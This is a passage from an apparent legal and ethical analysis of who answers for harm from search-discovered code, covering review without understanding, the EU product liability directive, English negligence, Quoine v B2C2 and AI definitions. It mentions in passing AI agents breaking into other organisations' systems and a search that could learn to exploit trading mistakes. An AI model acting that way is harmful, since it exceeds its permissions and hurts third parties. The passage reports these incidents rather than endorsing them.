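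One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers reported human error, although the control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the reactor and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also put off repairs to a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

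In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off in autonomous mode. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. DW also reported that crash investigators considered the driver's failure the main cause. She was therefore hardly just a scapegoat. Elish questions whether anyone should have given a person that job, since people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly from automation.

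In a discovery run, the reviewer is the person most likely to end up in this position, because their name is on the approval. The comparison with Elish's operators has limits, since a reviewer normally has hours or days to decide and can refuse. The programmer who merged the encryption routine seems to have had real control, but a reviewer with one hour and no access to the evaluator would have very little. An investigator should therefore establish how much time, access and authority a reviewer had before blaming them.

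Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the cause emerged over months of inquiry before the press took an interest. This suggests that a slow investigation may protect the person nearest to the failure, although it is only one case.

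### Approval without understanding

Sometimes there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame for a decision, even though someone signed it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, define the condition in their title roughly as follows:

vacuum(*D*) ⇔ *D* happened, and nobody had both authority over *D* and capacity for *D*

Authority is the formal right to make decision *D*. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision involves and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it.

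Romanchuk and Bondar attribute the lack of responsibility to the volume of changes. If coding agents submit 200 changes a week and a reviewer can properly understand only 20, she will approve most of them because the automated tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They argue that adding tests makes it worse, because reviewers under time pressure read fewer changes when they have more test results to rely on. A company can slow down, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the software deploy itself and accept liability for the results.

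The argument is plausible, but Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and extra tests could still prevent more failures than the lost reading would have caught. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites older research that provides some evidence. Farrag and Saber point out that even before coding agents existed, an approval recorded an action and not what the approver understood. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects. However, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components where reviewers had participated little in reviewing the changes. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that real review prevents some defects that a bare approval does not.

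Volume is less of a problem for discovered algorithms, because people have to approve only the final code, however many candidates the search generates. But reviewers can lack capacity even for a single decision. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a reviewer with enough time can understand a change, which is not always true of discovered code.

A reviewer can still find out how much harm the code could do. For example, someone who cannot explain the four terms of the Borg rule can confirm that it only ranks machines with room for the job. That may be enough for capacity, which depends on knowing how the decision could go wrong, not why the search arrived at this rule.

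### Who wrote it and who answers for it

Matthias argues that no person answers for what the machine does because no person determined it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) separates authorship from responsibility with an example. A language model writes a division by zero, a developer approves the change without reading it closely, and a student cannot enrol at a university. The model still produced the faulty expression, even though the developer approved it. But that does not settle who should have caught the error, who owed the student a working service and who has to restore it, and these may be three different people. Camargo writes that to hold someone responsible, an investigator has to identify a contribution, a duty and evidence that connects them.

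People seem able to make this distinction about their own work. Camargo cites a study of 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. Participants felt less ownership of code as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to accept accountability for software in live use stayed fairly stable. Accepting accountability is easier in a study than after an outage, though, and Camargo notes that the research he cites did not examine behaviour after a failure.

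The archive can establish where a line of a discovered algorithm came from, but not who had a duty to check it. Such duties come from jobs, contracts and laws, and from the decision to run a service that other people depend on.

Matthias's argument does show that ignorance of the design can excuse an individual. In the warehouse, three people could each have a good excuse. The evaluator's author may never have seen the aisles in a busy week, the reviewer may have confirmed that the code met every written requirement, and the head of operations may have relied on an honest report that all tests had passed.

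The company's position is different because it employed supervisors who knew about crowding and arranged for none of them to see the test plan. It also replaced a working routing rule to save money. It didn't need to understand the new rule to know that nobody could explain it, and it chose to deploy the rule anyway.

Some people doubt that a company can be morally to blame when none of its staff are. Accountability doesn't depend on this, because a company can owe an explanation for its decision either way. The company would have the same excuse as its staff only if it had consulted the people likely to know, tested the rule under realistic conditions and limited the damage it could do. If the worker was still hurt, perhaps nobody was to blame, but someone would have to bear the cost of the injury.

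## Strict liability for defective software

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so it can settle who pays for an injury even when nobody is to blame. The European Union has had a strict liability rule for defective goods since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ends that dispute for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. The lawmakers give their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that open the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

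Claimants must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to show how the defect arose, so the lack of a human designer is not in itself an obstacle. The lack of a designer matters more when the claimant needs evidence, or when the manufacturer argues that nobody could have found the defect.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

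Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud (recital 13). The directive does not require a claimant to identify anyone's error, although Voigt (2026), in *Produkthaftung*, starts from the idea that product liability is "based on human error during production", which may describe the usual case.

Under Article 4, a company is a manufacturer if it develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, presents itself as the maker by putting its name on one, or develops one for its own use. A company that sells code discovered by a search could argue that the search, not the company, developed it. This argument would probably fail, because the company had the product designed and sells it under its own name.

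The rule on own use covers companies that never sell their software. It applies through the term "putting into service", the first commercial use in the EU of a product not previously on the market. A logistics company that runs a discovered routing rule in its own warehouse is therefore the manufacturer of that routing rule. Small firms may not expect this. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, treats the tools he builds and uses himself as outside the law because he does not put them on the market. His reading is harmless if the tools can hurt nobody else, but a warehouse operator should not rely on it.

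A company can also become a manufacturer by changing someone else's product. Under Article 8(2), a company that buys warehouse software and uses a search to rewrite the routing module is liable as the manufacturer if the rewrite is a "substantial modification" made outside the original maker's control. Where product safety law sets no other test, that means a change that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new danger or alters or increases an existing one. An update containing discovered code brings an older product under the new law if it meets the same test.

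Open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 14, contributing to such software does not count as making it available on the market. Google would therefore probably not be liable to someone hurt by AlphaDev's sorting routines or the encryption routine, which both went into open-source libraries. A company that builds such a library into a commercial product would be liable, even if it does not know that a search produced the routines.

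### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any of these, does not count. Most known deployments could fail without causing any of the listed damage. If the Borg rule placed jobs badly, Google would waste capacity and its business customers might lose sales, but neither could claim. A fault in Spanner's compaction rules might destroy stored files. Someone who lost family photos could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed, but a photographer who lost a client's pictures could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI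 agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent harms people, but not if it loses their money.

Warehouse routing is the clearest case for a claim, because people work among the vehicles. PacBio's sequencing instruments are a harder case. If a wrong genetic result led to the wrong treatment, the patient would have an injury, but its immediate cause would be information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. The law professor Gerhard Wagner, who advised the German parliament on its new law, concludes in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that wrong medical advice from a chatbot falls outside product liability even if it harms someone's health. The blog KI-Codex notes that a faulty output can also be a symptom of defective software. That view seems stronger for an instrument people buy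 for accurate measurements, but no court has yet had the chance to decide.

Under the property rule, if a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can use the strict rule, but the owner of a van used only for business has to rely on ordinary German tort law. Wagner calls this result absurd and would like Germany to cover business property too, but doubts that EU law allows it, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient.

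### What makes code defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so poor performance alone is not enough. Gallego's kernel that was slow on an untested setting would not be defective, but the one with the wrong constant could be if it ran in a car's braking system.

To apply this test, a court considers how people could foreseeably use the product and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The manufacturer is therefore not excused if the evaluator left out a foreseeable condition of use. A warning does not help much either, because under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing its possible side effects. A notice that nobody fully understands the code would therefore not be a defence.

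Under Recital 32, which concerns products that learn after release, a manufacturer that "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This would cover the self-updating scheduler that Jiang and colleagues propose. It would be strange to treat the manufacturer of code that no longer changes more leniently, since that manufacturer had a chance to test the final version.

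Discovered code often replaces something that worked, and a claimant might point out that the old routing rule never hurt anyone. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one is or was in use, so this comparison would not be enough. That wording does not cover unreleased candidates. A safer candidate in the archive would show that the company could have used a safer routing rule, which is close to what claimants in many American states must prove in a design-defect case. In Europe it would be useful evidence, but the court would still have to decide how much safety the public could expect.

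### Tool provider or component maker?

If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim from the makers of both the component and the product. A component can be intangible, so code qualifies. It is much less clear whether a company such as Google makes a component when its service generates code for a customer.

The provider is arguably a component maker because its model generated code that ended up in the product. The exclusion for "mere source code" may not protect the provider. KI-Codex argues that a developer who hands source code to a manufacturer can still be liable once the manufacturer turns it into a product.

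The arguments against treating the provider as a component manufacturer are stronger. The provider supplies only candidates, and the customer's evaluator and staff turn one of them into a component. The search service itself is not a component either. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system. A routing rule keeps working after the search has ended, so the service looks more like a machine tool that the customer used in its factory.

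Even if a court treated the provider as a component maker, the provider could have a defence under Article 11. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. An evaluator is very close to a set of instructions, so a provider could use this defence when the customer forgot to score a safety condition. But this would be hard to prove without access to the evaluator.

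The provider of an ordinary discovery run is therefore probably only a tool supplier. But in a self-updating product, the search keeps running and the product may depend on it, so the provider's service could count as a component. A provider could also become a component maker by running the search itself and selling the result. For example, if Google supplies PacBio's error-correction model commercially, it is one, however it improved the model.

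### Evidence, and the firm that kept none

An injured person is unlikely to have the evaluator, the archive or the test results. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable way, and recital 42 allows it to require new documents that compile or classify what the defendant already has. A court could therefore order a company to list every condition it tested instead of handing over 6,000 raw programs.

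Trade secrets do not remove this duty, but the court can restrict who sees them. The German industry federation BDI wanted stronger protection, warning in its Lobbyregister entry (2026) that the new rules shift the balance against industry and could encourage abusive claims. Wagner proposes a confidential court procedure for sensitive evidence.

If the defendant does not disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective. The European Parliament and Council intended this as an incentive to comply, but Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it does not cover an archive that the company never stored. The table compares two companies that released the same faulty routing rule.

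| Step in the claim | Company that kept the archive | Company that kept only the released code |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hands over the relevant parts of the archive | Hands over the code |
| Refusal to disclose | Court presumes a defect | Same for the code, but no presumption for records that do not exist |
| Showing that proof is too difficult | Claimant must explain why the archive is not enough | Claimant can point to the missing records |
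| Showing that a defect is likely | Archive may supply the evidence | Claimant relies on the accident and on tests of the code |
| Defendant's reply | Can show what it tested | Has little to show |

Article 10(4) reduces the difference. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity. Under recital 48, the claimant has to argue that these difficulties exist but need not prove them, and in a case about an AI system need not explain how the system works. A missing archive would make this argument easier, but the claimant would still have to show that a defect is likely, and the archive might have contained the best evidence for that.

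How much this matters depends on whether the released code still exists. Strict liability concerns the state of the product, and an expert can run ordinary source code under the conditions of the accident. Someone with Gallego's held-out setting could show that the kernel with the wrong constant was faulty without seeing any earlier version. The company then gains very little from having discarded its archive. It gains more if it has since replaced the code without keeping a copy, or if nobody recorded the conditions in the warehouse. The claimant may then have too little evidence to show that a defect is likely, unless the malfunction was obvious, which creates a presumption of its own.

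Discarding records can also hurt the defendant, which needs evidence to rebut any of these presumptions and has the burden of proving its defences. A company that tested its code carefully therefore has good reason to keep its records, but one that tested carelessly may be better off without them, even though those are the records claimants would most need.

A legal duty to keep records of how software makers found their code could close most of this gap. Recital 46 provides for a presumption of defect when a product lacks the logging that safety law requires, but it refers to logs of the product's operation, not of the search that produced the code. The duty would have to last a long time, because a claim can start up to ten years after release, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. Repeating the search would not replace the records, since the provider may have changed its default model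 by then. Deliberate deletion after an accident is a separate problem, and the directive leaves sanctions for breaking a disclosure order to national law.

### The defence that nobody could have known

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might argue that this defence covers an algorithm that no human designed, because nobody understood the algorithm and so nobody could have found the defect.

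That argument is mistaken because what people knew is not the same as what they could have found out. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company itself knew. A company that never tried to understand its code has shown nothing about what knowledge was accessible. People can also discover that code fails without understanding why it works, as Gallego's held-out tests showed.

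A better version of the argument is that nobody can test every input. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion a second would take some 10²² years. But engineers can also read the code, test the boundaries of each branch or prove that a property always holds, as Gorantala and colleagues did for the deleted conversion step. The defence might succeed for a fault that none of these methods could have revealed, but such cases are probably rare.

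The German record supports this. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used the defence successfully. One reason is that German courts allow it for faults in design or instructions, but not for faults in manufacturing an individual item. A fault in a discovered algorithm would be a design fault because every copy contains it, so the defence would at least be available.

Countries can also restrict the defence. The law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Wagner explains that German lawmakers made liability stricter for these products because the risks of genetic engineering are especially hard to foresee. The same reasoning could apply to discovered code, and Article 18 lets a country remove the defence for a specific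 category of products if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. Wagner argues against singling out more categories because he thinks the rule should be the same for all manufacturers.

Another defence is that the defect arose only after release, for example because the system around the code changed. A manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within its control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control, and a company that runs discovered code in its own warehouse will usually have it for as long as it uses the code.

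### Several defendants and no way out by contract

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. If the tool provider is not a component maker, the deployer cannot recover a share from it this way and has to rely on the contract between them.

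Small software companies can get special protection by contract. Suppose a start-up with ten employees runs a search and sells the resulting rule to a large maker of warehouse systems. The two can agree that the large company will not seek repayment from the start-up if the rule causes harm. An injured worker can still claim from either company.

Article 15 forbids any contract or national law that limits liability towards the injured person. A tool provider's disclaimer can therefore determine which company ultimately bears the cost, but it cannot reduce what a victim receives under the directive.

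### Late national laws and the dispute over AI liability

Most of these rules take effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's survey from late summer found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. In countries that miss the deadline, the old national law continues to apply, and an injured person generally cannot sue a private company directly under an EU directive.

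National differences may remain even after every country has implemented the directive. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Missing records might therefore be less of an obstacle for claimants there, unless the EU's Court of Justice decides that the wording departs too far from the directive.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), if a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, though the company could have rebutted this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable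 agreement" between Parliament and the member states. Wagner thinks the withdrawal was right.

The dispute returned in October 2026, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament that split the parties supporting the Commission's president. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should answer for harm in the same way. She also wants a new law to cover harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in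 force. The Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

Van Sparrentak's comparison fits the new product rules fairly well, because the law will soon treat software that injures someone like an exploding charger. The larger gap is in coverage of financial losses and of harm from experiments with unreleased products. Kokalari's reply does not address this gap, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and document AI but does not compensate victims. *Catastrophic Liability* adds that the documentation the Act requires is available to the authorities but not to claimants. A new liability law could help a business that loses money through a bad scheduling rule, but only if the law covered ordinary code found by a search as well as AI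 models and agents.

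## Negligence, the missing programmer and laws written for AI

Negligence is the ordinary legal basis for claiming compensation from someone who was careless. The claimant has to prove four things:

- duty: the defendant had to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position;
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have;
- causation: this carelessness caused the harm;
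- loss: the claimant suffered damage of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen.

Negligence matters most where strict liability does not apply. As Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, England's strict liability law currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so code sold on its own is probably not covered. But negligence rarely covers purely financial losses, so a business that loses money through a bad scheduling rule will usually have to rely on a contract.

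The fullest guide to how English courts might apply negligence to AI comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It published its legal statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, but its statement does not bind any court.

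The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce is concerned with outputs that are hard to predict from the inputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. A discovery run fits this description, but most of the code it produces does not. Google's Borg rule, for example, always gives the same score for the same job and machine, and an engineer can read and edit it. Whether the code counts as AI matters little for negligence, because the taskforce applies the same principles to AI as to any other tool.

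### Duty and breach for each party

The deployer is the easiest party to sue. Suppose again that a discovered routing rule crowds a warehouse aisle and a worker is hurt. In English law, her employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is non-delegable, meaning the employer cannot pass it on to a supplier. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that such an employer would probably be liable for harm from AI even if it was not careless in allowing the AI to be used. The taskforce's example is a hospital trust that is liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool and then claims a contribution from the tool's developer.

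In that example the developer was at fault. The rule may not help the worker if the employer ran the search itself and nobody was careless, because this duty has traditionally required only reasonable care. The worker would then face a legal responsibility gap.

The claimant therefore gains from showing that a particular person made a mistake. An employer is vicariously liable for the carelessness of its staff, meaning it has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. It cannot be vicariously liable for the search, which is not a legal person. The mistake was most likely made by whoever wrote the evaluator, and the court would compare that person's work with what a reasonable engineer in the same job would have done. Leaving out a written requirement, as Gallego did on purpose by scoring only one value of *d*, would be hard to defend. If nobody had written down a requirement about crowding,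 the case would be closer, and the claimant would probably have to show that a reasonable engineer would have talked to the floor staff.

The company might also be careless in how it approved the code. The taskforce thinks that a professional who uses AI without testing its outputs, or without human oversight, is likely to be negligent. By analogy, a company that released a winning program without reading it or running it on fresh cases would have a weak defence. Following Google Cloud's published workflow would not help it much, since that workflow has no separate step for human review.

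The tool provider is much harder to sue. According to the taskforce, developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. The developer of a narrow application may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would struggle to detect. AlphaEvolve is closer to a general-purpose model, because customers use it for anything from databases to warehouses and Google does not see their evaluators. A company that sold a search service for warehouse routes, with a ready-made evaluator, would be closer to the developer of a narrow application.

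According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that a developer who has issued updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to owe a duty. On that view, a provider that began screening customers' candidates for known exploits might take on a new duty. A&O Shearman finds the position somewhat surprising because it could discourage safety work, but expects the legal risks of not updating to outweigh that disincentive.

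### Proving that carelessness caused the injury

A claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This is difficult when the mistake was in the evaluator, because nobody knows what the search would have produced with a better evaluator. An expert could add crowding to the evaluator and repeat the search 20 times. If the winning rule kept the aisle clear in 15 of those runs, the claim would look strong, since a civil court only has to find causation more likely than not. But the provider may have replaced its model since the original run, and the new searches would then be a poor guide to what the original model would have produced.

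It may be easier to argue that the company should have tested the winning rule on a busy week before release. The claimant must then show that the test would have revealed the crowding and that the company would have acted on the result. An expert can run that test on the released code without repeating the search. The taskforce also expects experiments to help, such as simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails.

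Missing records may hurt a defendant more in an English court than under the EU's product rules, which create no presumption about evidence a company never kept. A&O Shearman reports that English courts can draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, when the defendant's failure to record or keep information added to the uncertainty. A court might therefore hold the lack of an archive against a deployer who could easily have kept one, though no English court has yet applied this approach to AI.

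English law also relaxes the "but for" test when several parties each carelessly contributed to one injury and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant can then succeed by showing that a defendant materially contributed to the damage. This could matter if one firm wrote the evaluator, another reviewed the code and the warehouse changed its shifts without telling either. Within a single company it makes little difference, because the employer is liable for the carelessness of all its staff.

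### Doubts about the taskforce's conclusion

Some lawyers are less confident than the taskforce. Before the final statement, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for more clarity in the law, as Cross reports in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* (2026). In an earlier article on the draft, also titled *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya warned that significant questions would remain until courts decided actual cases. *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) points to academic work on how hard it is to use negligence to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to one system.

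Liability for highly autonomous systems is also in some doubt. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that courts may still struggle to hold providers of such systems liable without developing the law further. Both can be true, but a claimant suing over the self-updating scheduler that Jiang and colleagues propose would have little certainty about the outcome.

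The taskforce's confidence seems mostly justified for a discovered algorithm that stays fixed after release. People chose the evaluator and approved the code, and a court can judge those choices without a theory of how the search works. The weak point is foreseeability, because a defendant can always argue that no reasonable person would have expected the failure, and with unusual code that will sometimes be true.

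### Quoine v B2C2 and what the programmer knew

Negligence can apply even when no one programmed the algorithm, because the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Some other rules depend on what someone knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied such a rule to software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made about 98% of its market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new offers, and over six days offers ran low in the market in ether and bitcoin. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price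 available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software almost alone. The software calculated its prices from other offers on the exchange and could not run without any, so Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

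Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake can undo a contract if the other party knew of it, or should have known of it and also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

Four of the five judges solved this by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote B2C2's program. The program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, and they reasoned that such a program does what its programmer told it to do. They also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the trades. Otherwise someone could discover a mistake, leave the program running and profit from it.

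The court therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. Boonen could explain his choice of price, which he had lowered twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and that he thought trades at that price unlikely. Quoine's defence failed, and the court held the company in breach of contract.

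The majority also thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. This finding alone would have defeated the part of Quoine's defence that required actual knowledge.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, disagreed. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. The morning after the trades, Boonen himself had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine cancel the trades. The majority found this kind of hypothetical test artificial because both sides had chosen to trade without human review.

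### Who could stand in for the programmer

Most discovered algorithms are deterministic in the court's sense, but they still raise a legal difficulty because no programmer chose the rules they follow. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the consequences of the case, describes deterministic algorithms as applying "pre-programmed rules" and concentrates on AI whose outputs can vary. The trial judge also expected difficulties mainly with computers that might have a mind of their own.

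Suppose that B2C2 had found its fallback price with a discovery run whose evaluator rewarded profit in a simulated market. The evaluator's author would have chosen the simulated events but not the price. If those events included broken exchanges, and the evaluator counted windfalls from them as profit, the author should have known that the search might learn to exploit mistakes. The court asked about types of mistake, so the author would not need to have foreseen this particular one. If the simulation contained no such events, the author might have known nothing relevant.

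The judgment applies more readily to the approver. The court counted what the person running the program knew up to the moment of the contract, and an approver who sees a price 250 times the market rate can find out when it would apply. Deliberately not looking would be no defence, because the court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. But an honest approver may see a constant without understanding what it does, and so not know of any mistake.

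A court could also treat the company as knowing everything its staff collectively knew. This would stop a company from gaining an advantage by dividing the work among people who each know little. However, English courts have been reluctant to find dishonesty by adding together what several innocent people knew, and the *Quoine* majority looked at what individuals knew.

The approver therefore seems the best substitute, followed by the evaluator's author. But the lack of a programmer would still help the deployer. Quoine had to prove what B2C2 knew, and it could at least challenge Boonen's reasons at trial. A company with discovered code could truthfully reply that nobody had chosen the price. Mance's test would avoid this problem because it doesn't require a programmer, but companies would then be less certain that their automated contracts are binding.

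### Rejected candidates as safer designs

A claim under American product liability law can also succeed without a human programmer. In many states, a claimant who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, adopted this test in 1997. The claimant usually needs an expert to show that the alternative was practical when the product went on sale. California also lets claimants proceed without proving an alternative design. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

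These rules apply to companies that sell products, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In the warehouse example, the likely defendant would be a company that sold the routing software, because an injured American worker generally receives workers' compensation instead of suing her employer.

The archive of a discovery run might supply the alternative design. No court or scholar seems to have made this argument, so it is an inference from the test. An expert normally has to invent a safer design and defend it against the objection that it would never have worked. An archive may hold thousands of programs that the defendant has already run, with scores that show roughly how much performance the defendant would have lost by choosing each one.

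Suppose that one rejected routing rule would have added $30,000 a year in driving time but cut the yearly chance of a serious injury from 5% to 1%. If such an injury costs $1.5 million, the expected saving is

(0.05 − 0.01) × $1,500,000 = $60,000 a year

which is twice the extra cost. The defendant would struggle to call that alternative unreasonable.

The argument has two weaknesses. If the evaluator ignored crowding, the scores are not evidence of safety, and an expert would have to run the candidates through a new simulation. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because if each of 6,000 candidates had a 1% chance of avoiding this particular accident by luck, about 60 would have. Picking one of those would repeat the error of trusting a winner's score without a fresh test. The expert should therefore choose an alternative, then test it on other busy weeks and check that it creates no new danger.

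Sometimes the seed program is the better alternative. If the old routing rule had worked safely for years, nobody could call it impractical, and the dispute would be over whether the efficiency gain justified the added risk.

### Whether laws on AI cover the released code

Laws written for AI may not cover the code that fails, because that code may not be AI in the legal sense. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It defines AI as a system that varies in its autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A routing rule that only evaluates a formula probably does not infer anything. But the deployer also used the search that found the rule, and that search does infer, so a claimant could argue that it caused the injury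 through the code it produced.

The outcome may not matter much, because the barred defence was already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind the section, found no example of a defendant using the defence successfully. As an example of a failed attempt, it cites Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02.

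Business groups feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company in California cannot argue in its defence that the search acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the search would produce. Claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

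The EU's AI Act also requires a system to infer how to generate outputs before it counts as AI, but the classification matters more there because it determines whether a company has duties before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, offer a good argument for including discovered code. The Commission says inference can take place while developers build a system, and lists "search and optimisation methods" among the relevant techniques. A system does not have to keep learning after release. The exclusion for ordinary software covers rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a search helped to define the Borg rule. On this reading, the seven-line rule could be an AI system because a search found it, even though the same lines would be ordinary software if an engineer had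 written them.

Other passages suggest the opposite, because the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods if they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) cites a telecommunications program that optimises bandwidth and resources, which is close to what the Borg rule does. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Commission's exclusions contradict the Act's own explanation of inference. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the dispute. The table shows how the definition might apply to four cases.

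| Released code | Does it infer anything in use? | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Borg rule | No, it evaluates a formula | Probably outside, as resource management |
| JetBrains' B-tree | No, it stores and finds data | Probably outside |
| Warehouse routing rule | No, but it makes decisions that affect people | Unclear |
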